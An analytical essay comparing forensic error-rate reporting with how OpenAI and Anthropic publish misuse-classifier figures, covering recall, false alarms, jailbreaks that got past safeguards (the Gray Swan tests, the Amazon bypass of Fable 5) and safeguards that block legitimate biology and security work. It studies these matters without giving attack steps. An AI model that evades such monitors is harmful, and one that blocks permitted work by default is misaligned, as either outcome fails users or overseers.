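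The omission is easier to find in summaries of the research, such as PCAST's tables, than in the studies themselves. It also occurs in some of the tests laboratories use to check their examiners' skills. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* analyzes a 2023 test in which examiners compared four questioned bullets with bullets from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun, so nobody could make a false elimination. The false positive rate was 19.2%, excluding one bullet from an obviously different type of gun. That is far above the rates of around 1% in the FBI and Ames studies, so false identifications are still a concern.

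Even where researchers publish both rates, the numbers may not be reliable. Cuellar and colleagues concluded that all 28 studies had flaws serious enough to leave the true error rates unknown. For example, none of the researchers had shown that their guns and examiners were representative of real cases, and they ignored differences between individual guns when calculating confidence intervals. Those differences can be large. In the later FBI and Ames study, the share of same-gun cartridge pairs that examiners correctly identified ranged from 60% to 97% across 27 Beretta pistols of a single model. A jury could therefore learn little about the pistol in its case from an average miss rate.

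Some of the 28 studies also had their own closed-pool problem. Researchers gave examiners sets of bullets to sort among one another, so each firm answer narrowed the options for the rest. Examiners could get some comparisons right by elimination, which makes both error rates look lower than they would in separate comparisons.

### The bullet in the Nanon Williams case

A Texas murder case shows how a wrongful exclusion can help a prosecution. In May 1992, Nanon Williams, 17, and Vaal Guevara met two drug dealers in a Houston park. Shooting broke out, and one of the dealers, Adonius Collier, died with a shotgun wound to the head. The autopsy also revealed a badly deformed pistol bullet. Witnesses testified that Williams had carried a shotgun and a .25 caliber pistol, and Guevara a .22 caliber Derringer. Guevara admitted firing towards Collier but denied killing him. He testified for the prosecution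 in exchange for a ten-year sentence on a drug charge.

According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint*, a Houston police examiner told the jury in 1995 that the bullet was a .25 and that there was "no way in the world" Guevara's gun had fired it. The police had recovered Guevara's Derringer but hadn't sent it to the laboratory for comparison. With the bullet attributed to Williams, prosecutors could tell jurors that all the shots came from his guns, so they didn't need to decide which shot had killed Collier. The jury convicted Williams of capital murder, and the court sentenced him to death. A judge later commuted the sentence to life because of his age at the time.

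In 1998, a court ordered the evidence released for independent testing. Before handing it over, the same police examiner test-fired the Derringer and concluded that its bottom barrel had fired the bullet. An outside examiner, Ronald Singer, agreed, and said that a competent examiner should have had no trouble telling the bullet from one fired by Williams's pistol.

Michael Bromwich, whom the city appointed to investigate its crime laboratory, explained in 2007 that damage had made the bullet look like a .25. An examiner had classified it without using a microscope, and the laboratory let examiners co-sign reports without looking at the evidence. The mistake was an exclusion on class characteristics, the kind that Cuellar worries about. It also had much the same effect as an exclusion in a closed pool. Witnesses said that only two of the men had carried pistols, so excluding Guevara's pointed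 to Williams's, which the police had not found by the time of the trial.

The courts agreed about the bullet but disagreed about whether to grant Williams relief. In 2001, a state trial judge found that Guevara had shot Collier in the head with the Derringer. The judge recommended relief because Williams's lawyer had failed to hire a firearms expert, but the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals denied it in 2002. In 2010, federal judge Nancy Atlas ruled for Williams in *Williams v. Thaler*, explaining that the forensic mistakes had let the prosecution argue that Williams fired both shots into Collier's head.

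The Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling. Judge Davis (2012), writing for the court in *Williams v. Thaler*, accepted that the police examiner had been wrong and that the defense lawyer had performed badly. But federal law allowed the court to step in only if no reasonable judge could have agreed with the Texas decision. Witnesses had said that only Williams held the shotgun, and the medical examiner had testified that Collier was alive when the shotgun blast hit him and that it killed him. Williams's own medical expert couldn't say which shot came first.

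The courts established that an examiner had wrongly ruled out one man's gun and that prosecutors had used the error against Williams. They never found that Williams was innocent or that the mistaken exclusion had changed the verdict. A published false negative rate would probably not have prevented the error. The studies measure what examiners conclude after comparing marks under a microscope, and this examiner ruled out a gun that nobody had asked him to compare.

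### What the record supports

Cuellar wrote in the abstract of the 2024 version that focusing only on false positive rates "has led" to errors and miscarriages of justice. She names no case, and her two hair scenarios are disguised. The May 2025 version rightly drops the claim. To support it, someone would have to show that a wrongful exclusion led to an innocent person's conviction and that one-sided reporting caused the error. The Williams case is partial evidence of the first point but doesn't support the second.

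The known scandals mostly involve false or overstated identifications, as in the Mayfield and Cowans cases. Ankney's *Evolving Science, Skepticism, and Limited Evidentiary Value of Firearm and Toolmark Identification* describes an older example, the California case *People v. Kirschke*. An expert linked a bullet to a gun and testified that "no other weapon in the world" could have been the murder weapon. Court-appointed experts later said that nobody could make a positive identification. The first expert's wording closely resembles that of the Houston examiner, who was just as sure of an exclusion.

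Counts of wrongful convictions don't show how much exclusions contribute to them. *European exonerations* cites research that found false or misleading forensic evidence in more than 730 American exoneration cases, but that total doesn't separate identifications from exclusions. The Texas Forensic Science Commission mentions two of its earlier firearms investigations, one in 2015 into an examiner's mistaken exclusion of a gun as the source of a group of cartridge cases, and one in 2016 into an alleged false identification in a capital murder case. Neither error affected the outcome. Two cases are too few to compare the two kinds of error, and wrongful exclusions are less likely to be discovered.

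The defensible version of Cuellar's claim is therefore that wrongful exclusions can contribute to wrongful convictions, and that nobody knows how often they do. That is enough to justify measuring them, but it doesn't show that reformers were wrong to start with false identifications.

### Her recommendations and the examiners' side

Cuellar ends with five recommendations:

1. Validity studies should report both the false positive and the false negative rate.
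2. Researchers should test "common sense" eliminations like any others.
3. AFTE should ask for as much caution about identifications as about eliminations, and any extra information that examiners receive should be relevant to the comparison.
4. Examiners should warn investigators not to identify a gun by a process of elimination.
5. Researchers should take care over how they count inconclusive answers.

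The fourth would probably do the most to protect someone in Carl's position, and it takes almost no effort. Cuellar also thinks examiners shouldn't know whether there is a closed pool, which seems to conflict with asking them to warn about it. A laboratory could avoid the conflict by printing the same warning on every report.

Neither the FBI nor AFTE appears to have answered Cuellar directly, but both had already taken positions on parts of her argument. FBI researchers gave the two errors equal prominence in their largest firearms study. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate. The false negative interval is 1.89% to 4.26% for bullets and 1.16% to 2.99% for cartridge cases. An earlier account of the same research, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part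 1* (2021), adds that examiners were more cautious than usual about eliminations because they didn't have the gun. In real cases they often do, and may eliminate more readily. They would also have better evidence, so their false elimination rate could be higher or lower than in the study.

Another large study, *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, also covers both errors. Its results, counting only firm answers, suggest that an elimination raises the odds that two cartridge cases came from different guns more than a hundredfold, and that an identification raises the odds that they came from the same gun by about as much. If that holds in casework, most eliminations deserve a good deal of trust, though the study is among the 28 that Cuellar and colleagues consider invalid.

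The AFTE comment that mentions laboratory bans also urges caution about eliminations, because "eliminations are as sensitive and important as identifications". Cuellar welcomed this in 2024, but in *The Neglected Error* she complains that the guidance is often biased against defendants. If an innocent man's gun has the same class characteristics as the murder weapon, an examiner who hesitates to eliminate it leaves him under suspicion. AFTE doesn't ask for the same hesitation before an identification.

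She has a point, but it also reveals a drawback of her campaign. If courts and laboratories penalize false eliminations, examiners can protect themselves by eliminating guns less often, even when the guns belong to innocent people. To detect this, a study also has to report how often examiners correctly eliminate a gun that didn't fire the bullet. The false positive rate doesn't show this when examiners can decline to decide.

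Forensic examiners in general seem to accept that they make more false negatives than false positives. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey of 183 examiners from several disciplines, who estimated that false positives were rarer because their fields worked harder to avoid them. But 79% couldn't cite a source for their estimates, so the survey is better evidence of examiners' priorities than of their error rates.

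Another objection is that two error rates are the wrong summary. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, argue that error rates don't suit a method with more than two possible answers. The Texas Forensic Science Commission agrees and doesn't want examiners to quote rates from black-box studies as a measure of accuracy in a particular case. It proposes that laboratories instead publish a table of their own results, showing how often examiners answered "identification", "inconclusive" and "elimination" for items from the same source and for items from different sources. A second table would show how often examiners agree. The proposal goes further than Cuellar's first recommendation, because anyone can use the first table to calculate both error rates and see how many comparisons ended without a decision.

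## What AI developers publish about their misuse classifiers

A table like the one the Texas commission proposed would also let a reader calculate both error rates of a misuse classifier. The developer would only have to list how many test requests the classifier blocked and how many it let through, with harmful and harmless requests counted separately. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead published summary figures in the system cards and announcements that accompany their models. Some of these figures are error rates, but others that look like error rates measure how often a safeguard activates.

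### Recall and precision for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for both tiers of the biology safeguard on a model released in August 2025.

| Tier | What it has to tell apart | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic filter | Biology conversations from all others | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI later gave the reasoning monitor's job to its safety reasoner. The monitor missed 16.2% of the dangerous examples in its test, and 35.3% of its flags were wrong. OpenAI notes under the figures that it tuned the system for high recall at the expense of precision, and that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses. The topic filter's precision matters less to users because its flags only lead to a second check.

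OpenAI's figures therefore cover both kinds of mistake, but they don't include a false positive rate, and a reader can't work one out. The missing piece is the make-up of the test set. With P dangerous examples and N harmless ones, the conversion is:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × P / N

For the reasoning monitor, the factor multiplying P / N is about 0.457. If half the test examples were dangerous, the monitor flagged 46% of the harmless ones. If a quarter were dangerous, it flagged 15%, and if a tenth were, 5%. OpenAI states neither the number of examples nor the share that were dangerous, so the published precision could belong to a monitor that blocks nearly half of harmless biology conversations or to one that blocks one in twenty.

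The examples were also deliberately hard, including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. Both figures would probably be better on more typical requests. For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the results from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product with the same classifiers. This is reasonable for judging users' prompts but less so for judging answers, since a new model may word its answers differently.

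OpenAI lists a third figure for each tier, "system reliability", at more than 99.9%. This presumably measures how dependably the classifiers run, not their accuracy.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gives a result with a sample size. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, had people try to extract bioweapons information from GPT-5 through its online platform. They made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports, which OpenAI sorted into six kinds. OpenAI examined ten examples of each kind and found that the monitor on the model's answers would have blocked 58 of the 60. It attributed the other two to mistakes in its own grading, so by its count the monitor had no misses in this sample.

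Even with no misses in 58 independent tests, the true miss rate could be about 5%, by the calculation PCAST applied to examiners who make no errors. But ten examples of one jailbreak are hardly independent. Counting each kind of jailbreak once leaves six tests, and a monitor with a miss rate of 39% would pass all six about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that the monitor catches 97% or 100% of jailbreaks.

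### Recall alone for GPT-5.6

Eleven months later, OpenAI left precision out of the GPT-5.6 card. The card reports recall for the whole two-tier system, with separate figures for the check on the user's prompt and the check on the model's answer.

| | Prompt check | Answer check | Overall recall | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 19.4% |

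The system missed about one in 19 of the biology examples and nearly one in five of the cybersecurity ones.

Overall recall is higher than the recall of either check alone, so a conversation presumably counts as caught if either check flagged it. OpenAI defines recall this way for its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, and also calculates how much the prompt filter adds to the image filter's recall. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 shows the prompt check adds 5.1 percentage points in biology but only 0.8 in cybersecurity.

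If the two cybersecurity checks failed independently, both would fail on about 5% of the examples (0.251 × 0.202). They both failed on 19.4%, so they mostly miss the same conversations, and the second check adds little protection. This may be because the same safety reasoner judges both prompts and answers.

The test set again consisted of difficult material. OpenAI combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior it hadn't seen in traffic. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples there were or how many came from each source, although recall depends on the proportions.

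The number of examples also determines how precise the figure is. If there were about 100 cybersecurity examples, a 95% confidence interval around 80.6% would run from roughly 72% to 87%. With 1,000, it would run from 78% to 83%. The firearms and fingerprint studies reported the counts behind their rates, so PCAST could calculate an upper limit for each rate.

The biology recall figures in the two cards, 83.8% for GPT-5 and 94.8% for GPT-5.6, don't show that recall improved, because the first is for the reasoning monitor alone, the second is for the whole system, and the test sets differ. OpenAI says only that the GPT-5.6 reasoning monitor performed comparably to the one for GPT-5.5. In the card for GPT-6 Astra two months later, OpenAI describes the test set in the same terms and makes the same comparison with GPT-5.5. A monitor described as comparable could be slightly better or slightly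 worse at catching harmful requests.

OpenAI also claims in the GPT-5.6 card that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. This ratio is not an error rate. Recall can't exceed 100%, so the new safeguards could catch ten times as much of the same harmful activity only if the older ones caught 10% or less. If the older ones caught more, the extra blocks must include something else, such as activity that OpenAI used to allow, harmless requests, or a rise in attacks. OpenAI accepts that the new measures "can create friction for benign users" and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model, but it doesn't give a false positive rate, which would show how often harmless requests are blocked.

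OpenAI publishes more about a classifier that it expects other companies to use. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published for its detector of child sexual abuse images has separate sections on offline tests, performance in use and how to interpret precision. A company that builds the detector into its own service needs this information because it will have to deal with every false alarm. False alarms also affect users of GPT-5.6, but those users don't choose the classifier.

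### Anthropic's trigger and fallback rates

Anthropic said in its 2026 announcements about Fable 5 that the model's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. These figures give customers a rough idea of how often they will lose access to the stronger model, but neither is a false positive rate.

A trigger rate is the share of all sessions in which a classifier flags something. It includes correct flags as well as false alarms, and its denominator includes harmful sessions as well as harmless ones. A fallback rate is the share of requests or sessions that end up with the weaker model. A false positive rate covers harmless sessions only. With b again standing for the base rate, the first and last of these are connected as follows:

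trigger rate = recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)

When b is tiny, the trigger rate is almost the same as the false positive rate across all kinds of sessions. Anthropic's 5% figure therefore implies that the safeguards interrupt at most about one in 20 of Fable 5's harmless sessions overall.

People who use Fable 5 for harmless biology may get fallbacks far more often than the average user. Suppose 4% of sessions involve biology, and the classifier flags all of those and nothing else. The trigger rate would be 4%, well under Anthropic's limit, but the false positive rate for harmless biology sessions would be 100%. This is plausible because Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched the model.

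The trigger rate is even less informative about misses. If one session in a million is harmful, catching every harmful session instead of none raises the trigger rate by only 0.0001 percentage points. At that rate, Anthropic's classifier could miss every harmful session without visibly changing the 5% trigger rate.

The meaning of a trigger rate also depends on who is using the model. In the Gray Swan test of GPT-5, the safeguards blocked people trying to jailbreak the model once every four messages on average. Frequent blocks are a good sign when users are trying to extract dangerous information, but the same rate among ordinary customers would mean far too many false positives.

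The 85% figure, which comes from Anthropic's own tests across its products, is even harder to interpret because it is a relative change. If Anthropic measured the reduction from launch, roughly 15% of biology requests still fall back. The number of false alarms among them depends on how many requests the classifier is supposed to block.

The table below shows an invented case with one million biology requests, 100,000 of which belong to the categories that Anthropic wants to block. At launch, the classifier flags all one million. After the update, it flags 150,000, which is 85% fewer, but many different combinations of correct and false flags could add up to that total.

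| | Harmless requests flagged | False positive rate | Requests rightly flagged | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 900,000 | 100% | 100,000 | 0% |
| After a good update | 50,000 | 5.6% | 100,000 | 0% |
| After a bad update | 100,000 | 11.1% | 50,000 | 50% |

Anthropic could have truthfully made the same announcement about either update, although one of them lets through half of what it should block. It does give a reason to think its update was closer to the better one, saying it verified that the retrained classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. This is the announcement's only evidence about misses, and "generally" could mean 99% or 80% of the time.

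Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier flags content that is out of scope, and the scope includes dual-use fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design. If a harmless vaccine researcher asks a virology question and it goes to Opus 5, the less capable model, the classifier was right to flag the question by this definition. A false positive rate calculated this way would leave out that researcher's question but still include the requests in the safety margin.

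### Which error each company leaves out

The table sets these figures beside those of Alfano and colleagues, whose classifier at Reflection AI appeared earlier.

| Source | Published figure | Tested on | Sample size | Missing error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 topic filter | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% | Biology and other conversations | Not stated | False positive rate |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 reasoning monitor | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% | Earlier misses and borderline cases | Not stated | False positive rate |
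| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 biology | Recall 94.8% | Difficult real and synthetic cases | Not stated | False positive rate |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 cybersecurity | Recall 80.6% | Difficult real and synthetic cases | Not stated | False positive rate |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | Triggers in under 5% of sessions | Sessions of all kinds | Rounded figure only | Both |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 biology update | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Internal tests across products | Rounded figure only | Both |
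| Alfano and colleagues | Recall 67.6%, false positive rate 2.0% | Cybersecurity requests | 1,000 harmful, 750 harmless | Neither |

OpenAI does not publish the false positive rate, and since GPT-5.6 it has not published precision either, which would give some indication of that rate. Anthropic's two announcements omit both error rates but deal mainly with false alarms. They are therefore more useful than OpenAI's publications to a customer who wants to know how often the safeguards will block legitimate work, but less useful to someone worried about weapons.

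OpenAI reports recall but omits the false positive rate, the reverse of the omission Cuellar complained about in forensic science. If the error rate that matters is the one for the verdict people rely on, as the *Mitchell* court's reasoning implies, OpenAI has kept the more important of the two. But recall is hard to judge without the false positive rate.

Alfano and colleagues report the most useful figures in the table, although theirs look the least impressive. They give the size of the test set, so a reader can work out that a 2.0% false positive rate means 15 false alarms in 750 requests, and that the true rate for such requests could plausibly lie between 1.2% and 3.3%. Their classifier's recall of 67.6% is lower than the 80.6% OpenAI reports, but without OpenAI's false positive rate, readers cannot tell which classifier is better.

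### Refusals by the model itself

System cards also contain safety figures that readers can easily mistake for classifier results. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they test this training without the classifiers. OpenAI's results for biology are as follows.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
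| Safe responses to dual-use requests | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not needlessly refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

OpenAI reports both kinds of error for its models. GPT-6 Astra gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of the severe requests and needlessly refused 2.2% of the harmless ones. The GPT-5.6 card contains the same kind of table as well as recall figures for the classifiers, so OpenAI already had a set of harmless biology requests. It could have measured the classifiers' false positive rate by running them on those requests.

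OpenAI's figures for Sol show why the model's results and the classifier's results should be kept separate. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model writes it and the classifier then misses it. If these failures were independent, about 0.3% of severe requests would get through (0.057 × 0.052). The actual rate would be higher if some jailbreaks fool both, so OpenAI trains the model and the classifiers separately to make their mistakes less likely to coincide. The two rates also come from different test sets, so their product is a rough illustration at best.

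For harmless requests, the errors of the two layers add up instead of multiplying. Sol refuses 1.1% of these requests itself, and the classifier blocks an unpublished share of the rest. The 98.9% in the table doesn't account for the classifier's blocks, so it isn't the share of harmless biology requests that get an answer. Each added layer tends to reduce misses and increase false alarms, so a developer that reports only recall will make every new layer look like a pure gain.

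OpenAI gives some indication of how much legitimate work its full set of safeguards prevents. Security teams often write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real, before deciding what to repair first. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with standard access and 92% with the access given to members of Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted defenders. The model can evidently do the work, so the safeguards must account for nearly all of the difference. Whether a block is a false alarm depends on whether a defender or a criminal made the request. The comparison also doesn't separate the model's refusals from the classifiers' blocks.

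No single error rate can describe OpenAI's system for everyone, because its access rules give vetted users looser safeguards and give accounts that OpenAI considers risky a model that refuses a wider range of requests. Anyone who publishes a rate needs to specify which of these groups it covers.

The same confusion can arise with guard models, which are classifiers that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's is gpt-oss-safeguard, which the company describes as similar to the safety reasoner in its recent cards. In a technical report on the model, OpenAI says the safety metrics show how it behaves as a chatbot. The company advises against that use but tested it because people could still use the model that way. A buyer looking for a miss rate could easily mistake the chatbot results for one.

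Refusal figures also go out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card from November, notes that the company adjusted when the two new models refuse high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, regularly tests how many hazardous prompts a model refuses and how many harmless ones it answers. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) shows that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57% in early November, a change after release that a system card written at launch would not include.

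A test of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release shows most clearly why the layers need separate figures. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how OpenAI supplied versions of the model with and without the biology classifiers, and SecureBio asked them for help with evading biosecurity screening. The versions with full safeguards refused every time, but an early version without the classifiers hardly ever refused. The classifiers had hidden a serious weakness in the model's own training. OpenAI then provided an updated version, which refused every request on that test even with the classifiers off.

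## The case for judging a classifier by what it misses

One possible defense of OpenAI's choice to publish recall without a false positive rate is that a miss can do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm denies one user a good answer, but a miss could contribute to an epidemic among people who never used the model, and fixing the filter afterwards wouldn't undo the harm. On this view, people should judge a misuse classifier by its miss rate.

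*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed five cases in which people hid what country they were in while trying to get Claude to help them enhance a pathogen or toxin. Those cases don't show how many others went unnoticed, or whether these users meant harm. Anthropic also says its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else.

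### When a flag is worth its cost

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out a general rule for decisions in which one mistake costs more than the other. Let C_alarm be the cost of flagging a harmless request, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through, and p the probability that a particular request is harmful. Correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the request then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_alarm, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

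p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should block a request when it is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad, that threshold falls to 9%. Blackstone's ratio treats a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, which puts the threshold for convicting at 91%. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.001%, so the developer should block even a request that is 99.99% likely to be harmless.

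In airport security, missing a bomb is far worse than searching an innocent passenger, as Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should then refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%. By the same logic, a misuse classifier should flag questions about enhancing a virus at a lower probability of misuse than questions about guessing a neighbor's wifi password.

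Elkan also warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. When Fable 5's classifier flags a request, a weaker model answers it, so the cost of a miss is only the extra harm that Fable 5's answer makes possible, which can be close to zero. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. By that account, the miss gave attackers nothing new. The miss still hurt Anthropic and its customers, because the US government put export controls on the model after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone for nearly three weeks.

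### How rarity offsets the cost

The threshold rule applies to one request at a time. To judge a classifier over all its traffic, a developer needs the expected cost per request, where b is again the base rate:

expected cost = b × miss rate × C_miss + (1 − b) × false positive rate × C_alarm

If one request in a million is harmful, the miss rate applies to that one request and the false positive rate applies to the other 999,999. One percentage point of miss rate then matters as much as a tenth of a point of false positive rate only if a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Other ratios give very different trade-offs between the two rates.

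| Cost of one miss | Flag when the chance of harm is above | One point of miss rate is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 alarms | 0.1% | 0.001 points of false positive rate |
| 100,000 alarms | 0.001% | 0.1 points |
| 1 million alarms | 0.0001% | 1 point |
| 10 million alarms | 0.00001% | 10 points |

A miss must therefore be more than a million times worse than a false alarm, not just thousands of times worse, for a percentage point of miss rate to matter more than a percentage point of false positive rate. That may well be true for biological weapons. Suppose a false alarm wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time and a pandemic would cost $1 trillion. If one miss in a million led to a pandemic, the average miss would cost $1 million, as much as a million false alarms.

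Nobody knows whether one in a million is the right figure. OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent assumes that an attacker would have to probe the model for weeks or months to cause harm. A single missed request would therefore usually give an attacker only part of what they need, which lowers the average harm from a miss.

A low miss rate can be more valuable when an attacker needs many answers. Suppose an attacker needs ten answers that the classifier should block and gets one try at each. If the miss rate is 20% and the misses are independent, the chance of getting all ten is about one in ten million. Halving the miss rate to 10% makes that chance about 1,000 times smaller. In practice, a trick that works once often works again, so the attacker's chances would be better than this and the benefit of halving the miss rate would be smaller.

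The base rate is uncertain too. Ling and Sheng point out that doubling the share of harmful cases has the same effect on the best decision as doubling the cost of missing one. A developer who overestimates the number of attackers tenfold will therefore set the same threshold as one who overestimates the damage tenfold.

The base rate also differs between subjects. If biology made up 4% of requests and included all the harmful ones, one biology request in 40,000 would be harmful. Blocking all biology requests would then be better than blocking none if a miss did more harm than about 40,000 false alarms. A classifier that can tell some harmful requests from harmless ones may do better than either policy, but a developer that doesn't yet trust its classifier has a reason to block the whole subject.

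A developer who considers a miss far worse than a false alarm may still be right to let some suspicious-looking requests through. Developers often train classifiers on a much larger share of harmful examples than real traffic contains, which makes the scores too high for real traffic. Elkan gives a formula for correcting them. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but only one real request in a million is harmful. A score of 91% then corresponds to a real probability of about 0.001%, which is the threshold for flagging if a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms. If the scores were accurate for the training mix, the developer should let through any request that scores lower.

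### The safety margin

OpenAI and Anthropic have both acted on the view that misses matter most. OpenAI tuned its GPT-5 safeguards for recall, accepting lower precision. It also said that its policy on dual-use biology errs on the conservative side, and that it thought refusing too many harmless queries was the more likely mistake.

Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers block both clearly harmful requests, such as those for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as those to find security vulnerabilities. The safety margin is in addition to both. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" at Fable 5's launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

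The margin catches harmful requests that look more innocent than they are. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may only get a request past the classifier if the request was already near the boundary, and answering a request within the margin is very unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic said the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor in this sense.

Anthropic's other reason was timing. It said the alternative to blocking almost all biology questions was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. This is a strong argument because biologists would have had to use a weaker model during a delay anyway. Compared with that, a false alarm that sends their question to a weaker model leaves them little worse off, and programmers get Fable 5 sooner.

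The argument gets weaker once a better classifier is ready. Anthropic announced its improved classifier on August 7, about two months after the launch, so its estimate of the delay seems reasonable. But Anthropic continued to block dual-use work and acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. For those researchers, the relevant comparison was now with the access they could have had through a vetting program, rather than with a delayed launch.

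Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind implicitly treated a miss as far worse than a false alarm when harmful requests are rare, even though they gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one request in a million is harmful, that weighting makes one miss as bad as about 100,000 false alarms. An earlier version used a weighting of fifty to one, which makes a miss as bad as about 20,000 false alarms. They changed it because the miss rates were extremely high. The table shows how the change affected the type of classifier they selected for further tests.

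| Test requests | Error measured | Fifty-to-one weighting | Ten-to-one weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False positive rate | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security requests that resemble attacks | False positive rate | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attack requests | Miss rate | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Miss rate | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Attacks disguised by another AI model | Miss rate | 69.61% | 42.46% |

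The miss rate for short attacks fell by 8.1 points, while the false positive rate on ordinary coding requests rose by about half a point. If both results held for all traffic and one request in a million were harmful, the change would be worthwhile provided a miss was worse than about 60,000 false alarms. Because Kramár and colleagues published both rates, a reader who disagrees with DeepMind's weighting can make this calculation and reach a different conclusion.

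### Weighting an error and reporting it

Even if misses do much more harm than false alarms, a developer needs to publish both rates, because the expected-cost formula includes both. A high C_miss is a reason to choose a lower threshold, but it doesn't show how many false alarms that threshold produces.

The false positive rate can be ignored only if false alarms do no harm. In that case, as Elkan notes, the best policy is to flag everything. Treating a miss as infinitely harmful leads to the same policy. A developer that answers any requests at all has therefore accepted that false alarms do some harm and that the harm from a miss is finite.

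The next table compares two invented classifiers with blocking every request and blocking none. In this example, one request in a million is harmful. The table gives the total loss from errors per million requests, where one false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

| | Miss rate | False positive rate | Total if a miss costs 100,000 alarms | Total if a miss costs 10 million alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
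| Classifier A | 5% | 1% | 15,000 | 510,000 |
| Classifier B | 4% | 3% | 34,000 | 430,000 |
| Block everything | 0% | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Block nothing | 100% | 0% | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

A reader who looked only at miss rates would choose to block everything, with B as the second choice. But if a miss is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, B is more than twice as bad as A, and blocking everything is worse than having no filter. B is better than A only if a miss is worse than about 2 million false alarms. Even a reader who thinks a miss is that bad needs both classifiers' false positive rates to see that B is the right choice.

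In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced that it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. Weaker models could already do what the technique had made Fable 5 do, so blocking it probably prevented little harm. Whether the new classifier was an improvement for the public therefore depends largely on the size of the increase in false flags.

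If a miss is worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to put more effort into measuring misses. If one miss is as bad as 10 million false alarms, a one-point error in the miss rate matters as much as a ten-point error in the false positive rate. A developer who accepts this should spend most of its testing budget on harmful requests and put the miss rate first in its system card.

### Who notices each error

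The best argument for publishing only the miss rate, which holds even if misses are no more harmful than false alarms, is that companies already have a reason to reduce false alarms. Users notice them and complain or switch to a competitor, even if the company never publishes a rate. Nobody notices a miss, because the person who got the dangerous answer won't report it, and the potential victims may not be customers. Outsiders can also estimate the false positive rate by asking harmless questions and counting the refusals. To measure misses they would have to send dangerous requests, and OpenAI bans users who try to create biological threats and may report extreme cases to the police.

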